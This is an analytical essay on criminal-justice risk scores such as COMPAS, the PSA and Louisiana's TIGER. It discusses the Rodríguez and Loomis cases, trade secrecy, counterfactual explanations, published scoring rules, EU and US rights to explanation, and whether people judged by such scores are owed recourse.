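Rebecca Wexler, then at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, described Glenn Rodríguez's attempt to contest his COMPAS score in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery of a car dealership that left an employee dead. Twenty-six years later, he had taken college classes in prison, trained service dogs for wounded veterans and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him. One of its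 main concerns was his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

New York's version of COMPAS used the official disciplinary record and question 19 to evaluate prison misconduct. Question 19 asked the evaluator whether the person appeared to have notable disciplinary issues. The staff member who assessed Rodríguez ticked "yes".

Rodríguez could see that the answer to question 19 was wrong, but he couldn't tell whether it mattered, because Northpointe keeps its weights secret. He found out by looking at other prisoners' results. One man had the same answers as Rodríguez except on that question. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 after staff reassessed him and changed his answer to it from "yes" to "no".

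The reassessment ran the same program on the same man with one input changed, which is close to what counterfactual software does. It is strong evidence that question 19 could change a score substantially, but weaker evidence of how far Rodríguez's own score would have fallen, because his other answers may have differed and the account comes from Rodríguez himself. The comparison with the first man also suggests that the question can have a large effect, though two people can differ in ways their answers don't reveal.

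This counterfactual would have been useless as recourse, because Rodríguez had already behaved well for ten years and another person's opinion of him kept his score high. But it gave him excellent grounds for a challenge, and it persuaded the rehabilitation coordinator. She wrote to him in September 2016 that the answer should be changed and that the original assessment should not be used at his next hearing.

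No new assessment followed. Rodríguez wrote to lawyers, filed a formal grievance and, in January 2017, went before the board with the same score. The commissioners released him anyway. One of them remarked that he had been 16 at the time of the crime and was still young enough to rebuild his life. Good evidence of an error helps little if nobody has to act on it before the hearing, and Rodríguez was freed without getting his score corrected.

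He might also have objected to the board using this scale at all. Severson describes COMPAS's institutional misconduct scale as a predictor of misconduct inside jails and prisons. If New York's scale had the same purpose, its relevance to his behavior after release was doubtful.

### What trade secrecy kept from Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high on all three of its risk scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history,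 when ruling out probation. The sentences added up to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and his case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court as *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He argued that using the risk scores violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He said that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the method was secret, that the scores described groups of people when he had a right to an individual sentence, and that they took his sex into account.

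The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It agreed that defendants have a right to a sentence based on correct information, but held that Loomis had been able to check the information that mattered. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could dispute any of those answers or use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong. The court added that he and the judge had received the same assessment.

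This reasoning is incomplete, because a defendant who reads the answers can find a mistake but can't tell whether correcting it would change the score. Rodríguez could tell only because another prisoner's reassessment happened to supply the missing comparison. The point about the judge's copy is weaker still. Wexler notes in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that the court relied partly on the judge having no more access to the secrets than the defendant did, but a judge who can't check a score can't protect the defendant from errors in it.

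Secrecy affected the argument about sex even more. Loomis said that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the software scored men and women the same way, then compared each person with a norm group of their own sex. Nobody in court could establish which account was right. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She also thought the court was wrong to refuse Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

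A counterfactual could have settled part of this dispute without revealing any weights. Northpointe could have rerun Loomis's assessment with his sex switched and reported both the raw score and the final one. If only the final score changed, the norm group would be the likely cause.

But the answer probably would not have won him the case. The court held that taking sex into account makes predictions more accurate and so benefits defendants as well as the justice system. It also held that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. He had not brought a claim under the Equal Protection Clause, which limits when the government may treat men and women differently.

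The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score may help a judge decide whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the determining factor. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that courts may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

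Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now state these limits, and the court wanted it to warn judges that:

- the company has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies question whether the scores classify too many minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares people with a national sample, had not been validated on Wisconsin's population, and needs regular monitoring and updating
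- its makers designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update the list of warnings as new research appeared. The warnings are sensible, but they are identical for every defendant, so they can't help a judge recognise when a particular defendant's score is wrong, and they give the defendant no new facts for contesting it.

The hardest claim for Loomis to contest was the trial judge's counterfactual, made at a later hearing, that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. Nobody can rerun a sentencing hearing without the score to check this, as one could rerun a program without one of its inputs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the judge's statement, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. If such a statement is enough to defeat a challenge, even a defendant who proves that his score was wrong may gain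 nothing.

The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024) compares a system that nobody in court understands to a witness whom the defendant cannot cross-examine. Companies reply that they would lose their investment if competitors could copy their methods. Wexler argues that a protective order meets this concern by letting the defence examine a secret but not spread it.

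The experience of other companies supports her. According to her Washington Monthly article, the makers of STRmix, a DNA analysis program, let defendants examine its source code under a protective order, and they still claim 54% of the American market. When a federal judge made New York City disclose the code of its own forensic program to one defendant, his experts quickly found an undisclosed function likely to help the prosecution. If someone breaks a protective order, the company can sue, but a prisoner can't recover the years lost to an incorrect score.

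### Judges and the Public Safety Assessment

Even with full access to a tool, a defendant has to persuade a judge. Yacoby and colleagues interviewed eight judges about the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and found that counterfactuals did not persuade them. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed the PSA, which gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and the risk of missing court, and includes a warning flag for violence. Each jurisdiction uses its own table to convert these results into recommended release conditions.

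The researchers based their invented defendants on 500 real cases of men charged with non-violent crimes in an Iowa county. For each defendant, a computer searched the possible changes to the PSA's nine inputs and kept every single change that would alter the recommendation. The judges came from two states and had spent an average of 16.4 years on the bench. Each judge's video interview lasted about an hour and covered 4.4 cases on average.

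When one judge saw a version of a defendant with one missed court date instead of two, he asked whether the man now had only one. Others were confused when the screen listed some changes that would make the recommendation stricter and some that would make it more lenient, because they could not both be true of the same man. Hypothetical pending charges were especially confusing because the judges wanted to know what the charges were.

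After the first four interviews, the researchers began coaching judges with a live presentation. Nearly all of the remaining judges could then explain correctly what a counterfactual was, but the coaching did not change their decisions. Yacoby and colleagues warn that misreading a counterfactual could do real harm. A judge who detained someone because of a hypothetical conviction would probably be violating that person's right to due process.

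One judge did see a use for counterfactuals. If a small change moved the recommendation by several steps, this judge would want to know why the PSA was so sensitive. The judge might also use them to decide what to ask about at a hearing. For example, if an old missed court date was driving the recommendation for a defendant who had since gone through treatment and changed his life, the judge could discount it. A counterfactual used to contest a score should likewise direct attention to a fact that deserves a closer look.

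The judges' main objection, that the hypothetical changes had never happened, doesn't apply when the change corrects a mistake. Suppose a lawyer argues that her client would be low risk with two prior offences. A judge can object that he has three, unless she can show that the record is wrong and he really has two. The counterfactual then describes his actual history, and shows that the error changed his risk rating. The study didn't test this kind of argument, since nobody in it presented a counterfactual on a defendant's behalf.

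Eight volunteers from two states can't represent American judges, and the researchers tried only one way of displaying the information. The judges were used to the PSA without counterfactuals, and no real person's liberty depended on their answers. They may also have understated the tool's influence on them, since several said they focused on the details of the case but also described deferring to the tool's recommendations.

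A later experiment suggests that the PSA may matter less than its critics and supporters assume. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reported a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received the PSA's results in some cases and not in others. The results had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The trial did not involve counterfactuals, but its finding makes it less surprising that explanations of the PSA's recommendations changed nothing. Correcting a score will also have little effect if the judge is barely influenced by it.

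### What a single counterfactual leaves out

Many counterfactuals are true of any decision, and the agency that chooses which to disclose may not want a challenge. It could tell a man that he would have been rated low risk with a shorter record, without mentioning that he would also have been rated low risk if he were a woman. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on any counterfactual that changes an improper feature, even if the software found a smaller change to another feature. Which change is smallest depends on a debatable measure of distance, and the size of a change has no bearing on whether the feature was a legitimate reason.

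Changing improper features one at a time can also miss the problem. Suppose a court has ruled out both youth and sex as reasons for a high rating, and a lawyer tests them on the man of 23 in the invented model, who has three prior offences and a felony charge:

| Change | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | High |
| A woman instead of a man | 0.6 | High |
| Aged 30 instead of 23 | 0.1 | High |
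| A woman of 30 | −0.2 | Low |

Changing the defendant's age or sex alone would not help him, but changing both would, which shows that he is rated high risk only because he is young and male. With k features to test, each with one alternative value, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations of changes, which is three for two features and 31 for five.

Even the right counterfactual may be only part of the argument needed to contest a score. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. To challenge the rejections, he needed to know that better test results would have got him an interview. He also needed to show that his results reflected his bipolar disorder, and that the disorder did not affect his work. Similarly, a defendant who learns that unemployment raised his COMPAS violence score still has to explain why unemployment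 should not have raised it.

A counterfactual can also help someone argue that a generally accurate model is wrong about them. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue but would not be if he ate meat. Vegans often lack iron, but this man has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause an excess of iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. Similarly, a defendant whose score depended on a missed appointment with his supervising officer might contest it by explaining that he was in hospital that day. Without the counterfactual, he might not think to mention the hospital stay.

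Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find plain mistakes in the data. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debts wrongly, she will notice only if the explanation happens to involve her debts. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking them to confirm the entries. For COMPAS, this means giving defendants every answer that affects the score, then using counterfactuals to find which disputed answers matter.

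More broadly, they propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who understands both the model and the law. With one such question, Rodríguez could have learned what he had to piece together from other prisoners' results. The limit is meant to protect privacy, but it would also protect trade secrets. If a score is simply the sum of ten weighted answers, someone could work out every weight with 11 well-chosen questions, provided the program returns the raw score.

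The proposal covers only decisions that a computer makes by itself. Huang and Grote set aside cases in which a model advises a human, which include every use of COMPAS by a judge or parole board. In those cases, the defendant has to challenge both the score and how the judge or board used it. Huang and Grote's caution about treating counterfactuals as an easy, self-sufficient remedy therefore applies even more strongly to risk scores.

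### Publishing the scoring rule

If an agency publishes a short scoring rule, anyone can work out every counterfactual without asking for permission. Arnold Ventures has done this for the PSA. These are the points for its new criminal activity score:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| A prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
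| A prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| A prior sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

A total of 0 gives a score of 1; 1 or 2 gives 2; 3 or 4 gives 3; 5 or 6 gives 4; 7 or 8 gives 5; and anything higher gives 6.

A 22-year-old man with a pending charge and one recent missed court date has a total of 6 and a score of 4. If the missed court date is an error, his total falls to 5 and his score stays the same. If the pending charge is an error, both his total and his score fall to 3. His lawyer can do this sum quickly at court and see that the pending charge is the entry to check first. One of the judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study couldn't see why a young defendant with no previous criminal history scored 2. The rule would have helped, because it shows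 that youth alone accounts for that score.

Researchers have found even shorter rules for the ProPublica data. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2018), Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, among them the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, published one that predicts rearrest within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
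- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A man of 30 with five prior offences can see from the rule that he would have to prove two of them were recorded in error to change his prediction. The rule also has an obvious flaw, because its first line predicts an arrest for every man under 21, whatever his record. Anyone who reads the rule can object to that line, whereas reviewers of the Pennsylvania score missed a similar flaw.

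The rule predicts about as accurately as COMPAS does on these data. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) gives this as the main reason for rejecting secret tools. It argues that a company deserves protection for its inventions if the public needs them, but that simple models developed by academics at no cost to the courts do equally well. It also argues that people can properly debate a model's fairness only if they can see the model.

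Rudin and colleagues illustrate the problem with secrecy by trying to reconstruct part of COMPAS. In Northpointe's equation for violent risk, each year of age has the same effect. Someone with no record before the current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the equation is right, a plot of scores against age should have a straight lower edge. In the Broward County data, the edge bends for both the violent and the general score. They estimate that ageing from 20 to 30 lowers the raw general score by 0.56, while ageing from 51 to 61 lowers it by only 0.21.

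The bend is real, but its cause is uncertain. The test assumes that at almost every age somebody had the most favourable answer to every question, and Rudin and colleagues could not check this for the interview questions about work, education and drugs. They argue that, after allowing for age in this way, the scores do not necessarily depend on race, contrary to ProPublica's analysis. But they accept that only the company can confirm their reconstruction. The debate over COMPAS has therefore relied for years on guesses about a formula that the company could publish.

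Their other concern is mistakes in the data. They found many people in Broward County with long criminal histories and surprisingly low scores. Typing errors, missing records or unknown features of the formula could explain this, and outsiders can't tell which. Data errors can endanger the public as well as defendants. Rudin and colleagues mention a case where a mistake in a transparent scoring system contributed to the release of a man who then committed murder. Transparency doesn't prevent mistakes, but it makes them easier to find. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) likewise lists the difficulty of verifying a score's inputs among the main problems with secret tools.

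Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied on behalf of Northpointe in the commentary *Setting the Record Straight*, and Rudin and colleagues answered them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). The company complains that critics exaggerate how complicated the risk scores are. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, which concerns an earlier paper, rejects the claim that the risk assessment uses 137 inputs. It says the assessment uses six and that most of the 137 questions measure needs.

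The two counts are compatible if some of the six inputs combine several answers. According to Rudin and colleagues, the general score draws on two ages and 26 questionnaire items, grouped under criminal involvement, work and education, and substance abuse. A defendant could reasonably check 28 facts. But this list omits criminal associates, which the company's guide names as a factor. The company's reply strengthens the case for disclosure, because a formula with six inputs would be easy to publish and understand.

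Equivant objects more convincingly that researchers probably developed and tested a rival two-question scale on the same large sample, without checking it elsewhere. An agency would likewise need to test the rule list locally before using it, because the list comes from one county's data. Publication can also encourage gaming, but the risk is small for tools like the PSA that use age and official records, and greater for COMPAS, because defendants supply some of the answers.

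### Legal rights to an explanation in late 2026

Wachter and colleagues found no binding right to an explanation in the GDPR, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has since recognised one in Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had arrived at its result.

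The court held that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might meet this duty by explaining to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests, a procedure that Loomis did not have.

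The court's view of formulas is compatible with the case for publishing scoring rules, because a layperson can't interpret hundreds of weights but can use the Public Safety Assessment's table of points without help.

The ruling does not directly govern criminal courts or prisons. The GDPR does not apply to public authorities when they prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. A separate law, Directive 2016/680, covers that work. It lets people see the data authorities hold about them, but does not list the logic of automated decisions, the phrase the Austrian case depended on, among the things they may see. A prisoner in Catalonia who wanted to understand his RisCanvi score could cite the judgment as a persuasive example, but would need a right from another source.

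The EU's AI Act may eventually supply one. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to a crime. Tools that help police or prison authorities assess the risk of reoffending without relying solely on profiling count as high-risk and will have to meet standards for data quality, documentation and human oversight. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

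The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an authority bases a decision with serious effects on a high-risk system. The authority must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right suits criminal justice better than the GDPR does because it covers decisions that a human makes with a computer's help, but it doesn't specifically require counterfactuals. Because the right depends on the high-risk classification, it will probably have little effect on reoffending scores before December 2027. The Act may not cover simple points systems at all, since its definition of AI is not meant to include rules that people write entirely by hand.

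The United States has no general equivalent, and much of the recent activity there is voluntary guidance. In *Critical Case Studies*, Roberts (2026) presents worked examples from a Council on Criminal Justice task force, including one on tools that classify state prisoners. The examples are meant to help agencies decide whether and how to use AI, and they give prisoners no right to see a calculation.

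Idaho has gone further with a 2019 law that requires pretrial risk assessment tools to be transparent and opens the records used to build and validate them to public inspection. If a court considers such a score, the defendant may review all the data and calculations behind it, and the tool's makers cannot use trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. With that information, a defence lawyer could work out any counterfactual. The law applies only to pretrial tools, so similar laws elsewhere would not have helped Loomis, who was assessed after his guilty plea, or Rodríguez, who was assessed after decades in prison.

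## Whether people judged by a risk score are owed recourse

Idaho's law lets a defendant check how a pretrial score was worked out, but it doesn't require that anything the defendant does could lower it. The best-known argument that institutions owe people this further power is *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020). It starts from the way people plan their lives:

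1. People pursue goals through long chains of steps. Someone might take a vocational course to get a certificate, use the certificate to get a second job, and save the wages for a holiday.
2. Such plans make sense only if people can trust that the rules are regular and understandable, and that they can put things right when a step fails.
3. Software and bureaucracies now control many of the steps. One refusal can defeat every goal that depended on it, as when a refused car loan costs someone a job and the means to support a family.
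4. After a refusal, people can plan their next move only if they know what would get them a better decision.
5. They need this throughout their lives, not just once.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano conclude that people should have a standing power to get unfavourable decisions reversed, and should know they have it. They call recourse a "modally robust" good, an idea the philosopher Philip Pettit uses for goods that deliver a benefit across a range of possible circumstances. Friendship is one, because a friend would still take your side if it became inconvenient.

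A single reversed decision therefore does not amount to recourse. New York's parole board released Glenn Rodríguez, but by this standard he was lucky, because he never had a dependable way to correct his score and other commissioners might have kept him in prison.

The argument also has a Kantian version, in which human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life. People can't exercise that capacity under rules they have no way to understand.

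Venkatasubramanian and Alfano count appeals against faulty data as part of recourse, so a defendant whose prediction is fixed may still have recourse if his record contains an error. They want every refusal to come with a list of changes that would reverse it, a deadline for making them, and a contact for people who think they already meet the conditions. They argue that anyone who makes the changes in time should get the benefit, even if the rules have since become stricter, and that relatives or court-appointed representatives should be able to act for people who can't act for themselves. They want panels of experts and affected people, not programmers, to decide which changes count as actionable.

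### Bail, sentencing and parole

Most of Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's examples concern loans, jobs and university places. A rejected borrower can save money and apply again, or try another bank. But a defendant can't take his case to a competing court, and the court usually sentences him only once for a given crime.

The fourth premise is therefore weak at sentencing. Advice that comes with the sentence is too late to affect it, though a defendant who receives it some weeks earlier might have time to enter treatment. A defender of risk scores could add that criminal law gives everyone recourse in advance, because people can avoid prison by not committing crimes. This is a good answer for the ordinary penalty but a poor one for any extra time that a score adds, because nobody can plan around a secret formula.

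The third premise applies fully at a bail hearing. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people whose driving licences were suspended lost their jobs. Jail disrupts working life at least as much. The defendant also hasn't been convicted of the alleged crime, so the state can't justify his detention as deserved punishment. His claim to recourse is very strong, but he has only days to use it, so a quick way to correct his record would help him more than advice on changing his life.

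All five premises fit parole and prison classification, where officials decide repeatedly and prisoners have years to prepare. According to ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a “moderate risk”* (2025), Calvin Alexander was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug crimes in Louisiana. To prepare, he had trained for a trade, taken classes on controlling his anger and entered a drug programme, and he had a clean disciplinary record in the run-up to his September hearing. The state's TIGER score rated him a moderate risk, and under a new law only low-risk prisoners can seek parole.

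A history of parole violations weighs heavily in that score. Alexander told ProPublica that he had once broken his parole for a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. He couldn't undo that, and the law applied to people already in prison. Under Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's proposal, any advice the board had given him on how to earn release would have stayed valid until a stated date. ProPublica found that no other state uses such scores to bar people from parole automatically, so his case is extreme, but it shows what the second premise is meant to prevent.

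Liberty matters more than credit, which strengthens a prisoner's claim to accurate data, intelligible reasons and a fair chance of release, and makes false promises worse. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulates many people following recourse advice while the threshold for a good outcome can shift. It measures reliability as the probability that someone who followed the advice gets that outcome. Recourse was rarely reliable across nine versions of the simulation, each lasting 50 rounds. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) finds that advice can become invalid over time even when the method takes causes into account. A legislature can prevent some of these failures in parole by fixing the threshold for people who have already received advice, whereas a university with limited places may have to raise its threshold when more people qualify.

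### Desert and public safety

A retributivist would say that defendants are owed a sentence that matches what they did and how blameworthy they were, rather than recourse. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (Starr, 2014) describes Bernard Harcourt's version of this view, in which he argues that prediction makes punishment depend on who the defendant is. Recourse could then add a second injustice. If two people were equally to blame for the same burglary, one might serve less time for having found a job before the hearing.

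This is a serious argument against sentencing people by risk, but it doesn't justify withholding recourse where courts already sentence that way. Many courts also mix the two aims. According to Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice Decision-Making*, eight in ten judges in a recent survey thought sentences should reflect both blame and the risk of reoffending. Lewis reports that supporters of risk-based sentencing usually defend it through "limiting retributivism". In the version Slobogin (2021) describes, desert sets a range of sentences and risk assessment guides the choice within it. If a burglary deserves between two and four years, recourse could then shorten the burglar's sentence by at most two years.

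Indeterminate sentencing, which Slobogin (2011) discusses in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing*, leaves more room for recourse because release depends on periodic reviews of risk. A prisoner could work towards each review, but he and his family couldn't plan around a release date as they could with a fixed sentence. The argument from planning can therefore favour a fixed sentence with no recourse over an indeterminate one that offers plenty of it.

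The public-safety objection is that some facts predict crime well even though nobody can change them, and that ignoring them will seriously harm potential victims, who have plans too. The American Law Institute, which drafts model laws, makes this argument in its commentary on sentencing. As Starr quotes it, a system that ignores reasonably accurate predictions "knowingly permits victimizations in the community that could have been avoided".

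Starr replies that the same commentary concedes high error rates in predicting serious crimes by individuals. She adds that risk scores don't show how a particular sentence would change the person's risk, which is what a judge most needs to know. A judge can't tell from a 60% chance of rearrest whether another year in prison would lower it. These replies weaken the objection but don't defeat it, because locking people up based on imperfect predictions can still prevent some crimes while they are in prison. But a tool can use fixed facts and still allow recourse, as long as those facts don't settle the result by themselves.

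Closing off release also costs money that a state could spend on other ways of improving safety. The Crime and Justice Institute, a nonpartisan research group, predicts that Louisiana's rollback of parole will double the state's prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion for new prisons (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026, *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*). The governor's office has dismissed such concerns. The forecast covers the whole rollback, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the risk score.

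Advice may also encourage gaming, as PATTERN's points for prison programmes do. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano answer that an action counts as manipulation only if the fact it changes shouldn't matter to the decision. They think some manipulation is justified, for example when a Black job applicant uses a different name to get a fair reading. For defendants, the better answer is that an agency can reward actions that it can verify and that are worth taking anyway, such as completing drug treatment.

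### Traits outside a person's control

Starr objects to using demographic, financial, family and neighbourhood facts to decide whether and for how long to imprison someone. On Missouri's scale, which runs from −8 to 7 with higher scores better, an unemployed person who left high school early scores three points worse than an employed graduate. Someone under 22 also scores three points worse than someone over 45, while having been to prison before lowers the score by only one point. Starr argues that sentencing by sex or poverty is almost surely unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court has rejected unequal treatment based on generalisations about groups, even accurate ones. Other scholars disagree, including J.C. Oleson, who concludes that the tools would pass even the courts' strictest test.

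Starr may look like a natural ally of recourse, but the two positions conflict over which facts a score should use:

| Fact | Could the person have avoided it? | Can they change it now? | Would Starr allow it in a sentencing score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past convictions | Usually | No | Yes |
| Youth | No | Only by waiting | No |
| A parent's criminal record | No | No | No |
| Unemployment | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |

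Advocates of recourse care most about what a person can change now, so they would welcome a score that falls when someone finds work. Starr thinks such a score punishes people for being poor. Retributivists care about what a person could have avoided, so they can accept a score that counts past convictions, even if it leaves a defendant with no recourse. A rule against detaining people for traits they cannot change would treat a long record of violence like a parent's crimes and exclude both, which few people would accept. A more defensible principle is that the state shouldn't detain people longer because of facts they neither chose nor can change in time to matter.

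Youth is the clearest case under that principle. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, find that age alone can explain almost 60% of the variation in COMPAS's violent risk score, more than criminal history, sex or race. Yet American law often treats youth as a reason for leniency, because young people have less control over their impulses and give in more easily to their peers, traits that also make them more likely to offend.

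Stevenson and Slobogin accept that a judge may weigh both effects. They worry that "high risk" sounds like a verdict on someone's character, so a judge who doesn't know that age produced the rating may treat a young defendant as more blameworthy. They compare this to a Florida case in which a trial court accepted that a murderer's serious mental illness reduced his blame, but sentenced him to death partly because the killing was so gruesome. The state's Supreme Court reversed the sentence because the gruesomeness resulted from the illness.

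The case for using fixed traits is strongest where blame isn't the issue. John Monahan, a leading expert on violence risk, would limit sentencing to risk factors that also bear on blame, namely past and present crimes. But, as Starr recounts, he defends using demographic factors in civil commitment, which confines people because they are dangerous, not to punish them. The same reasoning would seem to allow courts to consider age at a bail hearing. *Risk Redux* (Monahan and Skeem, 2013) distinguishes risk from criminogenic needs, as COMPAS does with its separate scales. An agency could use fixed facts to estimate risk and changeable ones to choose what help to offer. A prisoner who accepted the help would get a shorter stay only if the agency also reassessed his risk.

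Excluding age would also hurt some older prisoners. Palo Alto University reports a survey in which more than three quarters of American adults were open to counting advanced age in a defendant's favour. A score that ranks people can't favour the old without ranking the young as riskier, but a legislature could use the score only to release older people sooner, without lengthening anyone's sentence.

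### The charge that recourse shifts the burden

Critics also object that recourse makes individuals responsible for adapting to a decision that may be unjustified. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that recourse usually begins after someone has fixed the target, such as a loan or a job, and so neglects why that target seemed worth pursuing. Ji worries that software can present a path as a person's own choice while weakening their ability to question it. A wrong path then does the most harm to people with little money, few trusted advisers and no room for mistakes.

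Ji doesn't discuss criminal justice, and part of the argument doesn't apply to prisoners, who don't need software to make them want freedom. But the official target is a low predicted chance of rearrest, and a prisoner who follows advice on reaching it has no say in whether it is a fair condition for release. As with scores that count needs, officials may also blame him for failing when the help he needed was unavailable. Philosophers who ground recourse in people's real opportunities have an answer to this last problem. On their view, as Huang and Grote describe it, advice has value only if it gives people genuine options, so advice to take a course that is full has no value.

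Venkatasubramanian and Alfano anticipate the wider objection and ask why a society can't help people now while also pursuing reform. They point out that people with money and connections already have recourse, since they can hire a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket or call in a favour to get a job. Refusing to extend recourse to others would leave that advantage in place. Their argument is persuasive for individuals, since a prisoner who could go home next year shouldn't have to wait for a better parole system.

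The argument is less persuasive about institutions, because an agency can cite the recourse it offers as a reason not to change its rules. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose a partial remedy, an upper limit on how hard a recommended change may be. Anyone whose easiest option exceeds the limit would still see that option, with a warning that it may not be worth pursuing. The agency could count these cases, and a high count would be evidence that the rules need reform. This would put some of the burden back on the agency, provided that it publishes the count and somebody has the power to act on it.

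### What a court or legislature can do

An audit might prove that some people can never get a low rating. One of them could be the 30-year-old man with six prior offences and a felony charge from the invented model. He scores 0.7, and at 46 he would still be just above the threshold.

The court or legislature could drop the score. *Punishing Risk* (2018) argues that using such tools at sentencing distorts decisions and may increase imprisonment. Without the score, officials would go on predicting risk by intuition, which is harder to audit. Starr finds no persuasive evidence that the tools predict better than judges do, so the loss of accuracy may be small. But dropping the score wouldn't give the man recourse either. New York's parole commissioners seldom told people what to change, even people with low scores.

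A legislature could instead restrict what officials may do with the score. *Assessing Risk* recounts that Virginia, after abolishing parole in 1994, adopted its sentencing tool to reduce imprisonment for nonviolent crimes. The state uses it to divert the lowest-risk 25% of prison-bound drug and property offenders to other punishments. Under such a rule, the score wouldn't help the man with six prior offences, but it wouldn't add to his sentence either. The public would give up whatever safety comes from holding high-risk people longer, and people with high scores they can't change would still see others leave sooner.

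Restrictions are also hard to enforce once a judge has seen the score. In a small experiment with invented cases, Starr gave all participants the same facts about two defendants, but gave only half of them risk scores. Those with scores imposed the longer sentence on the riskier defendant, while those without imposed it on the other defendant, who seemed more to blame. The participants weren't judges deciding real cases, so the result is only suggestive. Criminal justice lacks detailed rules for how officials use risk information, and *Judging Risk* argues that lawmakers and judges need to regulate it.

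Adding changeable factors comes closest to providing recourse. Suppose the invented model subtracted 0.2 for each completed course. The man with six prior offences would need four courses to get a low rating now, while a man with three would need one. People with the longest records would still find it hardest to get a low rating unless the agency gave courses more weight. That could make predictions worse if courses do little to reduce crime. The agency would also have to pay for enough course places. If it added employment or education instead, it would face Starr's objection that poor people would serve longer sentences for being poor.

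The last option is to keep the score and disclose that the person can't lower it. This is easy for an agency that has its own formula, though a vendor may resist. Stevenson and Slobogin similarly want tools to show which factors contributed most to a score, so that a judge can see when a rating mostly reflects youth. But the man would be held just as long if nobody acted on the disclosure, and some judges might take "cannot be lowered" to mean that he is beyond reform.

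The right choice depends on the decision. At bail, defendants rarely have time to improve a score, so disclosure and a fast appeal would help them more than adding changeable factors. At sentencing, the conflict with desert is greatest, and a rule that lets scores shorten sentences but not lengthen them seems the best compromise. Parole boards have the strongest reason to add changeable factors, because prisoners have time to act and the board will see them again. Disclosure alone is not enough under an automatic bar like Louisiana's, because a prisoner who learns that his score is fixed has no hearing at which to say so. The state could restore the hearing and keep the score as one piece of evidence, which would have let Alexander tell the board about his classes, his trade and his treatment. The board would then have more work, and some releases would end in new crimes.
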